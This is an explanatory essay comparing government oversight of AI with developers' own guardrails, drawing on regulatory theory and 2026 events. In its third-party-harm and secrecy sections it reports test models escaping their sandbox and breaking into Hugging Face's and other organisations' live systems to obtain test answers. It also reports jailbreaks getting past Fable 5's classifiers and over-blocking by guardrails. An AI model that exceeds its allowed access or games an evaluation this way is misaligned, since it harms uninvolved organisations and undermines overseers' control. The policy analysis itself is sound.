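# Government oversight of AI and developers' own guardrails: who should decide what

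## What guardrails and oversight are, and the arrangements that combine them

Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell AI models that write software, draft contracts, tutor schoolchildren and help chemists plan experiments. A single model can do all of this, and the company that trained it cannot know in advance what each customer will ask. Some requests are dangerous, and people disagree about who should set the limits on them. Some want governments to make rules for AI models, inspect the models and punish companies that break the rules. Others would leave the limits to the companies, which know their own models best and can change them quickly. Most proposals give some decisions to a public authority and the rest to the company.

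### The basic terms

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many tasks and that firms can build into many products. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines it similarly, as a model that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of tasks competently, and can go into a variety of other systems. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far.

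The developer is the company that trains the model. A deployer is a company or public body that builds a product on someone else's model or uses the model in its own work, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot or a hospital that summarises patients' notes with AI. One company can have both roles. OpenAI, for example, trains its GPT models and also runs ChatGPT. The Act uses different terms. It calls the developer a "provider" and a firm that builds a model into its own product a "downstream provider", and it uses "deployer" only for those who use an AI system in their professional work.

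A guardrail is any limit a company places on what its model will do or on who may use it. Public oversight means rules, inspection and enforcement by a public authority that can act without the company's consent. By this definition, a government laboratory that tests a model at the developer's invitation is not yet exercising oversight, because the developer can ignore the results. The definition is close to the sociologist Philip Selznick's description of regulation as "sustained and focused control exercised by a public agency". Koop and Lodge (2017), in *What Is Regulation?*, note that many scholars across disciplines rely on Selznick's wording. They also describe a much looser usage that includes every mechanism of social control, even private ones. Under that usage, a company's own guardrails already count as regulation, so two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about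 whether AI is "regulated".

### One request, from user to answer

Suppose a programmer pastes a file into a coding assistant and types "find the security flaws in this code". The same list of flaws would help someone repair the program or break into it. A software firm, the deployer, owns the assistant and pays a developer to use its model.

How an AI system responds to a request can depend partly on the user's account. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access and shows how the system responds at each. The sample request was for working attack code against a published flaw, to check that a repair had succeeded. On an ordinary account, the system either flagged the chat or declined and offered safer help, such as a tool that checks for affected versions. On an account that OpenAI had vetted as belonging to a security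 defender, it provided the attack code and instructions for running it. It refused a second request, to run the attack against a live machine, even from the vetted account. Only GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a version OpenAI previews with a small group under stricter checks, carried out that request. OpenAI says this version is not meant to be much more skilled than the ordinary model, and that its training mainly makes it more permissive. The developer therefore decides who counts as a defender and what that status allows.

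The deployer can also tell the model to discuss only the customer's code, cut off its access to other tools, or hold a risky step until an employee approves it. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) gives NVIDIA's programmable guardrails as an example of software that firms put around a model for this purpose. A deployer often knows things the developer cannot, such as whether the programmer's employer owns the code. It can usually tighten the developer's limits, but it can loosen them only as far as the developer allows.

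The next guardrail is the safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company's classifiers sort requests about cybersecurity. A request to build a chain of software exploits is plainly harmful, while a request to find security vulnerabilities is ambiguous because its purpose may well be defensive. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a frontier model that Anthropic released in June 2026, blocked both kinds. They also blocked some requests that were probably innocent. Anthropic made this "safety margin" wider than in any earlier release so that fewer dangerous requests would get through. The programmer in the example would have seen a notice and received an answer from a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

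That line can move from one version to the next. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2, released in November, produced about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 in early tests. Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before. Whether or not that is true, the developer decides how many harmless requests to block for each dangerous one it stops, and the affected customers can complain or switch to another provider.

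If the classifier lets the request through, the model may still decline it, because developers train their models to decline certain requests. This training, like the classifier, sometimes fails. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets past a model's guardrails, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The company therefore also reviews past use for patterns of misuse.

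The remaining limits apply mostly after the model has answered. Terms of use are a contract. The developer's terms bind the deployer, the deployer's terms bind the programmer, and anyone who breaks them may lose their account. Public law also applies, so a person who uses the list of flaws to break into somebody else's system commits a crime, whichever tool produced the list. A legislature can also regulate the model itself, by telling the developer how to test it or when it may go on sale. Without such a law, private companies set every limit that applies before the model answers.

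### Six ways to divide the work

The arrangements in the debate differ in how far the state reaches back into that chain. In order of how much the state decides, they are:

| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who punishes a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation by one company | The company | The company, or an outsider it invites | Nobody with legal power; customers, staff or investors may leave |
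| Joint voluntary promises | Several companies together, sometimes with a government's encouragement | Each company, or an industry body | The other members, by criticism or expulsion |
| Liability | Courts and legislatures, as a general duty | Injured people and their lawyers, after the harm | A court, by ordering the company to pay |
| Binding company rules | The company, because the law requires it to | The company first, a public authority behind it | The public authority or a court |
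| Fixed technical standards | A public authority, or a standards body it relies on | Inspectors or accredited testers | The public authority or a court |
| Prior approval | A public authority sets the test; the company supplies the evidence | The public authority, before release | The public authority, by refusing or withdrawing permission |

In AI, self-regulation usually takes the form of a safety framework, a published document in which a company says which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The company may bring in an external assessor to test its models or check its practices. It may also rewrite the framework when the rules become inconvenient. Promises made jointly with rivals are a little harder to change, because the rivals are watching. One such promise would be the scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks that Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft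 and Google in June 2026.

Under liability, the state acts through its courts. The developer decides for itself how much care to take, including whether to run a classifier, and pays damages if someone is harmed and a court holds it responsible. Liability can be combined with any of the other arrangements, and in most industries it is.

Binding company rules take several forms, under different names. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, call their version "enforced self-regulation". Each firm must write its own rules, the state ratifies them, and the state enforces them where the firm fails to. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, describe a looser form in which the law directs a firm to plan for a public goal but lets it choose how to reach that goal. Without ratification, a company can write undemanding rules and still follow them faithfully.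 IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026) notes that a few jurisdictions have begun to make risk management a legal duty for AI developers.

Coglianese and Lazer contrast their approach with two traditional kinds of fixed standard. A technology-based standard prescribes the equipment or method, and a performance-based standard prescribes the result. Applied to the programmer's request, a technology-based rule might read "every developer must run a safety classifier on questions about hacking". A performance-based rule might read "no more than one harmful request in ten thousand may succeed", which leaves the method to the developer. An inspector can check the first rule quickly, but it becomes outdated when a better method comes along. The second rule stays useful longer, but its value depends on the quality of the test, and nobody has a complete list of harmful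 requests to test with.

Prior approval bars a company from releasing a model until the authority is satisfied, so doubt or understaffing at the authority delays release. Under the other five arrangements, a company may release a model that worries the authorities, who must find grounds to act.

### Regulators that escalate

These arrangements need not compete. Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and Braithwaite, a criminologist, wanted to get past what they saw as a stale debate between supporters of strong regulation and supporters of deregulation. They proposed responsive regulation, in which the state intervenes more or less forcefully depending on how the industry behaves. A regulator starts with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then fines the firm, prosecutes it, suspends its licence and finally revokes the licence. Ayres and Braithwaite draw these steps as a pyramid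 because the regulator should need each step less often than the one below.

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the regulator needs the steps because nobody believes a threat to go straight to closing the firm. An agency whose only penalty is taking a television station off the air will hardly ever impose it, and the station knows this, so very harsh laws can produce very little enforcement. The steps also discourage stalling. A firm often saves money by haggling over a rule instead of obeying it, but that gain disappears if each refusal brings a heavier penalty and more frequent inspections. A regulator that begins politely also learns more. In the nursing home inspections Braithwaite studied in the United States and Australia, staff nearly always gave the inspectors a useful tip-off.

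A second pyramid applies to whole industries. It begins with self-regulation and rises to enforced self-regulation, then to direct commands with punishment at the regulator's discretion, then to direct commands with automatic punishment. In this theory, a credible threat of moving up keeps companies honest at the bottom, so a government that rules out tougher measures in advance weakens self-regulation too. Much of the evidence offered for the theory comes from places such as nursing homes and coal mines, where an inspector can walk in and see the hazard. Whether it carries over to AI depends partly on whether officials can learn to see the hazards in a model and are willing to move up the pyramid. Gunningham and Sinclair, in *Regulatory Theory* (2017), report mixed results in practice for their own extension of the pyramid, which adds industry bodies and outside groups as enforcers. One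 reason they give is that policymakers are unwilling to move up from the base.

A regulator that cooperates closely with an industry may come to serve it, which is known as regulatory capture. To prevent this, Ayres and Braithwaite propose giving a third party, such as a trade union or a consumer group, the power to watch both sides. Without one, Braithwaite writes in an online summary of *Responsive Regulation*, money will capture and corrupt the regulator. *Regulatory Theory* gives an Australian example. The head of the Trade Practices Commission, a former director of Australia's largest tobacco company, negotiated a corrective advertisement with the tobacco industry. The advertisement said that nobody had proven passive smoking dangerous. A consumer federation risked bankruptcy to challenge it, and the Federal Court found that the approved advertisement broke the commission's own statute.

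Grabosky, in the same collection, traces the related term "meta-regulation" to 1983, when one scholar used it for cost-benefit reviews of government rules and two others used it for agencies that regulate an industry's self-regulation. The second sense is the useful one here. Coglianese (2020), in *Regulatory Abdication in Practice*, defines meta-regulation as "deliberate efforts to induce private firms to create their own internal regulations". Binding company rules are a legal form of it. Meta-regulation is distinctive because the official examines how the company regulates itself. An official who practised it on the maker of the coding assistant's model would ask how the company chose the width of its safety margin, who approved the choice, and what the staff did when the last jailbreak report came in, rather than judge the programmer's request herself.

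### The decisions inside "government or developers"

The question of whether government or developers should be in charge combines at least five questions, and a person can sensibly answer "government" to some and "developers" to others.

Someone has to set a goal, for example that a model must not enable an amateur to attack a power grid, and choose a method for reaching it. How much of that risk to accept is a political judgement, and knowing how the model works does not settle it. The developer's knowledge is very useful for choosing the method. Ayres and Braithwaite would have the state negotiate the goal and leave the industry to work out how to reach it, as long as the industry does so honestly.

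A third party can do the verification instead of the state or the firm. Grabosky points out that a state may require a firm to hire an independent auditor or carry insurance, and that a large retailer can have more power over a supplier than officials do. For example, a supermarket chain may ask to see the pesticide records of the growers who supply a winery, and switch to another winery if it dislikes what it finds.

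The power to stop a release is also separate from the ability to find a serious fault in the model, and an assessor or official may have one without the other. The question of who bears the burden covers the precautions themselves as well as the harm when they fail. Some of the burden of precautions falls on people like the programmer, whose honest request the classifier blocked.

Who should decide may also differ between a model and a particular use of it. Wang argues that developers should limit what a model can do, while the organisation that will bear the consequences should make the final decision on whether an action goes ahead in its own business.

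The case of Claude Fable 5 shows how these decisions can be split among different organizations. Anthropic chose classifiers as the method, and researchers at Amazon found a way around them. The US government then applied export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. Before the model returned, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards. Nobody had settled the goal. Anthropic wrote afterwards that companies and governments had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before a government should act.

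## The argument for broad public oversight

Supporters of broad public oversight want a public authority to settle questions like the one Anthropic raised about jailbreaks, and to have the power to enforce its answer. Their argument has four premises:

1. Much of the harm from AI models falls on people who neither make them nor use them.
2. Outsiders cannot see what developers know about their models.
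3. Competition punishes a developer that is more careful than its rivals.
4. Decisions that affect everyone need a public mandate.

A reader can accept some of these arguments and reject others. For example, someone who trusts the developers' intentions may still expect competition to weaken those intentions, and someone who thinks the dangers are small may still want elected officials to judge how serious they are.

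### Harm to third parties

Suppose a guardrail costs a developer $20 million and removes a 1% chance of an accident that would do $5 billion of harm. On average it prevents $50 million of harm (1% of $5 billion), so society gains $30 million after the cost of the guardrail. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, because the rest falls on strangers who cannot make the developer pay, the guardrail is worth only $5 million to the developer, which loses $15 million by installing it. A developer that considered only its own finances would install the guardrail only if it expected to bear at least 40% of the harm.

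The same arithmetic can show that a guardrail does more harm than good. If this one also stopped customers from doing $35 million worth of honest work, society would be better off without it. Third-party harm is therefore a reason for somebody to count everyone's losses, and sometimes the total will justify a looser limit.

In July 2026 the third party was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had been measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. It used versions that refused fewer requests than usual, ran them without the classifiers that guard its public products, and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. The models escaped, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its live systems to get them, though nobody had told them to attack the company.

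The news led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of outside organisations. This time the cause was a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the models with internet access although Anthropic had told them they had none. For most of the time, the models mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. One victim was a security company that the model had not targeted and did not know existed. Anthropic later raised its count to four incidents, as Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues note in *Who Can Say No?* (2026).

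Breaking into other people's computers is already a crime, and Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thinks existing cyber laws are probably enough, according to Bolt (2026) in *Even After an AI Cyberattack*. His view carries some weight because his company was the victim. But hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in, as Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, and in the Hugging Face case no human directed the individual steps. CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) also warns that existing law may give no clear answer. Civil courts could still raise the developer's share of the harm towards the 40% in the example, and European officials are making their own inquiries into the incidents.

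The size of the harm is a harder problem for the argument. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that the incidents hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, no better behaved, could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is a forecast, and the incidents are weak evidence about how large the damage will be, although they are good evidence that a developer's mistakes can affect strangers.

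A developer's guardrail can hurt a third party. Fortune (2026) reports that when Hugging Face's staff first tried to fight an intruder with a model from a leading US lab, the model's limits on cybersecurity work got in their way. They used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme of wider access for vetted defenders. A regulator that required strict cybersecurity guardrails would need a similar exception, and would have to make it work before an attack began.

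### What outsiders cannot see

Hugging Face could see that an AI agent was attacking it, but when it disclosed the intrusion it did not know whose agent it was. It learned this from OpenAI the following week. Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organisations. By the time Anthropic disclosed this, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything, although the earliest incident dated from April.

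Published safety frameworks only partly fill the gap, because readers cannot tell from a framework whether the company follows it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asks a panel of reviewers to grade the companies. In its *AI Safety Index* (2025), the reviewers described a persistent gap between the companies' frameworks and their practice, and found that companies still lacked basics such as independent oversight and measurable thresholds. The institute has strong views about the dangers, but outsiders could not prove the grades too harsh without inside information that the reviewers also lacked.

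Developers, however, often don't know what is happening either. Drawing on a report by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up, Rosenbacke and colleagues write that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. Anthropic did not know about its own incidents for about three months. A law requiring both companies to tell officials everything they knew would have revealed little in June.

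Officials might not have done better with full access. According to a Council on Foreign Relations article, no institution, public or private, has yet evaluated frontier models at scale. CAISI, the US government's testing body, has a budget of $15 million, which the think tank Third Way considers too small for reliable and systematic assessment. Third Way still wants the government to vet frontier models before release, so it also has to argue for much more CAISI funding.

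Requiring developers to search for incidents and report them would help even if officials had no special insight. Anthropic started its review because OpenAI had published. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic might not have looked, and its victims might still not know. Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, and no outsider can tell which developers have searched their records properly. Governments also know things that developers do not. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), a set of proposals for legislators, argues that the government should test the most advanced models itself, partly because it has expertise and sensitive data.

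Amodei proposes that AI companies give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, continuing access much like an employee's, without waiting for a law. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic has committed to this, and OpenAI has promised the same. If it works, it answers much of the complaint about secrecy. But Third Way notes that a company can withdraw from voluntary review at any time, and Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. Only the first problem limits what outsiders can learn, and a law making access compulsory would fix it without giving anyone a veto over releases.

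### Competition and the careful developer

Fitting the $20 million guardrail might delay a release by a month, and a rival that releases on time might take $40 million of profit from the developer. The guardrail would then cost the developer $60 million, more than the $50 million of harm it prevents. Even a developer whose managers weighed strangers' losses as heavily as their own would hesitate to fit it. If every developer had to wait the month, no profit would move to a rival, and the cost would fall to $20 million plus whatever customers lose by waiting.

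This part of the argument is unusual because the heads of the companies make it themselves. For years Amodei hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies would compete on safety. In September 2026 he wrote that this was no longer enough. AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown him how a group of agents could behave. He proposed that developers "pace" the frontier, by which he means taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outside evaluators confirm it, without halting training. The plan has three steps:

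1. Each frontier company takes in embedded evaluators. Anthropic does so alone, and Amodei asks governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He thinks that parts of this would need government support to be legal.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

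Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and committed his company to the first step. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said that the details needed work, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. Such statements are easy to make. How the companies act when caution would hurt their business is better evidence, and it mostly supports the premise. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger levels, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to the companies' policies, sees the same pattern and concludes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that commitments seem to give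 way when they conflict with shipping a model. Some of these changes may have been sensible, since a company might drop a threshold that turned out to measure the wrong thing, but four leading companies moving in the same direction looks more like a response to pressure.

Microsoft joined the supporters of public oversight on 8 December 2026. *AI Safety Can't Wait* describes a race "being run without rules" and calls for mandatory government testing, before release, of the models that define the frontier. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that "the tech sector has created a system that no one within it controls", as Giella (2026) reports in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*.

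Large companies that ask for regulation invite suspicion. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, thinks Microsoft's proposals look like an attempt to keep smaller rivals from catching up. A self-serving rule can still be right, so it matters who would pay for it. The cost of pre-release testing of frontier-defining models would fall on a handful of rich companies. Microsoft's other proposals would affect more companies. Cloud providers, for instance, would have to check the identity of customers who buy very large amounts of computing power, and every AI agent would need a distinct identity and an accountable owner. Microsoft could absorb those costs more easily than a start-up could, so the suspicion is better founded for these proposals.

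Companies might also solve the problem without a regulator by agreeing among themselves to slow down. But under competition law, an agreement among rivals to hold back a product can be an illegal cartel. Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver before the companies coordinated, and Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement, using the executives' public statements as evidence.

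Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October the Trump administration was calling the exemption request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

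The companies may not need an antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asks whether existing law can distinguish genuine, narrow safety cooperation from a cartel. If it can, developers could agree on shared tests and perhaps on some delays. But they would still set the pace themselves, and their customers would have no say. A public rule that binds every developer avoids both the risk of a cartel and the temptation to break a voluntary agreement. It does not bind developers abroad, however, and Amodei concedes that the wish to stay ahead of China limits how far democratic countries will slow down. The competition argument is therefore strongest where the main rivals are under one government.

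### A public mandate

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a few providers of critical infrastructure access to Claude Mythos Preview, because the model could reportedly find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* calls the decision reasonable but objects that Anthropic alone made it. The article argues that no regulator could have required the restriction and that the next company might choose differently. The claim that no government could have stopped a release now looks too strong, since US export controls later led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5, but the objection that the company made the choice alone still holds. The article also argues that even the EU's AI Act requires developers to reduce serious risks without saying by how much, so the company still decides what level of risk is acceptable.

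Some AI companies also support broad public oversight. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use the technology. Microsoft thinks some capabilities may become too consequential for one private company to control, and wants legislators to create the necessary powers in advance.

Public alarm about AI provides less of a mandate than it seems to. A person who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast hasn't said whether Congress, a specialist agency, the courts or the companies should slow it down, or what trade-offs they would accept. Someone who favours "more regulation" in the abstract might answer differently if the question mentioned a year's delay to a useful medical tool. A majority's worry is a good reason for legislators to take up the subject, and it bears directly on how much risk to accept, but it is poor evidence about which institution would handle the risk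 best. The same goes for the alarm of insiders, who know more than most people about the danger but were not elected. More than 1,000 AI workers petitioned the US government, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

An elected government may decide to leave AI alone, which is a deeper difficulty for the argument. The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) describes President Trump dismissing insiders' warnings as a "HOAX" while Senator Bernie Sanders demands a ban on artificial superintelligence. The parties are also split internally, and the Republican governors of Florida and Utah are pursuing their own rules. If a mandate makes a decision legitimate, an elected government's choice of light regulation is legitimate too. The premise then supports the public's right to decide, including the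 right to choose self-regulation.

Supporters of oversight can answer that the United States has not really made that choice. Just Security notes that bills on frontier AI have stalled in committee, so the companies decide by default. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission who now writes for the Brookings Institution, similarly criticizes the accord that Trump reached with AI companies in the autumn of 2026. *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) argues that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

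### Some public role, or a broad one

Wheeler's own case is mainly about competition and the public interest. In Wheeler (2026), *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, he wants AI laboratories to make decisions with the public interest in view. He and Blair Levin had explained the problem two years earlier in a Brookings essay, Wheeler and Levin (2024), *With AI, we need both competition and safety*. Without enforceable standards that apply to everyone, they expected a "race to the bottom" in which some firms cut corners and society suffers the consequences. They proposed a supervised process for writing standards, a market that rewards firms for exceeding them, and continuing oversight of compliance. This would give the government a permanent role but leave much of the work to industry.

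An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggests a similar division. It would copy the American system for regulating stockbrokers, in which an industry body writes binding rules and the government can approve or change them. The Frontier Model Forum, to which nearly all the major laboratories belong, could become such a body if Congress gave it legal authority, made membership compulsory and put it under a supervisor. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) also argues that voluntary rules need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

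Others doubt that AI needs its own regulatory regime. Scholars discussed this question at Harvard Law School's Rappaport Forum in November 2026, considering what the Hugging Face attack reveals about how government should respond (Harvard Law Today, *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?*, 2026). Alex Pascal, also at Harvard, asks why policymakers should treat AI differently from other products. In Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Expert*, he recommends that they say what the technology is for, set the right incentives and means of accountability, and worry less about governing particular kinds of system. He makes a partial exception for truly autonomous agents and hopes that the Hugging Face episode was a wake-up call.

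Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "broad". Broad oversight can cover many uses, from hacking to homework, or many stages of a model's life, from training to sale. Just Security's proposal is narrow in both ways. A regulator could test a finished model and pause its release if the likely harm passed a high threshold, such as the 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage in California's law. The regulator could not interfere while the developer was still training and testing the model.

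That limit would protect research, but it would also have excluded the Hugging Face incident. The break-in happened during an internal test, and one of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Anthropic's incidents also happened during tests. Compulsory vetting before launch, as Third Way proposes, would have come too late in these cases. If these incidents are used to justify public oversight, that oversight should also cover development, at least for tests of dangerous abilities. Microsoft's proposed limits on AI systems that carry out AI research with little human direction would partly do this.

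The incidents provide much less support for oversight of many AI uses. If a chatbot that tutors schoolchildren explains fractions badly, the harm falls mostly on the school's own pupils, the teachers can see the mistakes, and the school can switch to a more careful competitor. Three of the four premises are weak here, and the fourth supports giving elected officials a say over what public schools use, which they already have. The case for oversight is stronger when a chatbot unfairly rejects job applicants, because they did not choose it and cannot see how it works. But the employer chose to use it, so a rule for employers might do more good than a rule for the developer.

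The premises therefore make a strong case for public power over a few severe dangers, including the power to inspect a developer's tests. Supporters who want to extend that power to every use of a general-purpose model would need to show that ordinary uses also harm outsiders in ways that customers, courts and existing regulators cannot correct. They would also need to answer the objection that officials lack the expertise and speed to do the job well.

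## The argument for leaving guardrails to developers

People can accept that AI can do harm and that developers will sometimes put profit first, and still want to leave guardrails to developers because they expect officials to do worse. They argue that officials know less about the models and work through laws that take years to change. They also argue that officials' rules impose costs on firms that have done nothing wrong, and that officials may use their power for the wrong ends. There is good evidence for each of these claims, but some of it supports improving public oversight more than doing without it.

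### Who understands the models

A developer observes a model through months of training, sees how customers use it, and records the jailbreaks its staff find. A regulator starts with only what the developer shares. For example, choosing how wide to make a classifier's safety margin requires knowing how many legitimate requests each setting would block, and the developer has that data. An outside official would have to guess, and a bad guess would either stop security staff from repairing their own software or let attackers through.

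Governments also employ few people who could make a good guess. Less than 1% of people with PhDs in AI go into government, according to Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, puts CAISI's budget at about $15 million a year, counting a $10 million appropriation for 2026 and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan.

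IFP reached the $84 million figure by listing CAISI's tasks, estimating the staff needed for each, and comparing the result with bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. It assumed a technical employee would cost about $350,000 a year, including overheads. Developing tests and standards would cost $24.6 million, and running the tests and monitoring the field would cost another $13.7 million. Most of the rest would go on outreach, support staff, computing and contracts. At $350,000 each, CAISI's present budget would cover 43 experts and nothing else.

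IFP wants a bigger CAISI, and what an agency needs depends on what it is asked to do. But FedScoop reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, whose bill would give CAISI a permanent legal basis, thinks the agency needs closer to $100 million, although the bill provides only $20 million a year. These sums are small for a government. IFP compares its estimate to the price of one F-35 fighter jet, and calculates that the United States would spend $850 million if it devoted the same share of its budget to AI testing as Britain does.

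A shortage that money can fix is a weak reason for the government to give up on a task. Frazier uses his figure to criticize the government's recruiting. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in the free-market Manhattan Institute's magazine, City Journal, also argues that CAISI has the right focus and needs more capacity. Some of the knowledge exists only inside the companies, so money would not close the whole gap, but a legal right of access would help.

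The premise is stronger while the funding is missing. An agency with 43 experts and the power to block releases would either hold up models that it could not assess or approve them on the developer's word. IFP notes that the federal agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to Claude Mythos weeks after its release. However, legislatures have little reason to pay for expertise that no law requires anyone to use, which is a problem with building up the government's expertise before giving it new powers. CAISI received the same $10 million appropriation three years in a row while the models became far more capable.

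### Rules that age badly

Even a well-staffed agency has to work through law, which is slow. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Society could easily change a technology while it is young, but the harm becomes plain only after businesses and habits depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

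Opponents of early AI laws fear that legislators will base rules on features of AI that will soon change. They can point to rules based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. Training compute was an attractive measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts and because, at the time, larger training runs fairly reliably produced more capable models.

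Developers then learned to reach the same performance with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate it falls to a tenth in 27 months, so a model that needed 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed his order would have needed only about 10²⁵ by January 2026. Developers also found that a model performs better if it works for longer on each answer, and a count of training operations leaves out that extra computation.

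DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, shows how poorly training compute had come to measure a model's capability. It rivalled OpenAI's GPT-4o on many tests, but its estimated training compute was about a third of the European threshold. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, that gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

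The European drafters had foreseen some of this. The Act lets the European Commission change the threshold without new legislation and designate a model below it as a systemic risk. Collingridge would probably have approved, because he recommended making decisions that people could easily reverse if they turned out to be wrong, rather than waiting for certainty. A threshold that officials can revise fits that advice much better than one that only a parliament can change.

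A company can change its guardrails faster than any official can, as Anthropic did when it adjusted Fable's classifiers between versions. It can also drop a safety commitment just as quickly.

Delaying rules has drawbacks too. Biden's order had also required companies to share the results of safety tests, including whether users could trick a model into bypassing its guardrails, but President Trump scrapped that requirement. A person familiar with the 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5 told Axios that an agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks might have made the controls unnecessary. This is one unnamed source, but the sequence fits the second half of Collingridge's dilemma, since the government put off making rules and then had to improvise when the problem arose.

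### What rules cost, and who pays

In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency at the time, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. In his view, rules that a rich company can easily follow can stop a poor one, and dozens of different state laws add to the damage while China catches up. Vice President JD Vance had warned in Paris that February that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

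In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that slowing AI down will cause deaths that better AI would have prevented. When OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft called for safety measures in September 2026, critics again warned that regulation could stifle innovation (Revell, *Top AI companies call for safety measures*, 2026).

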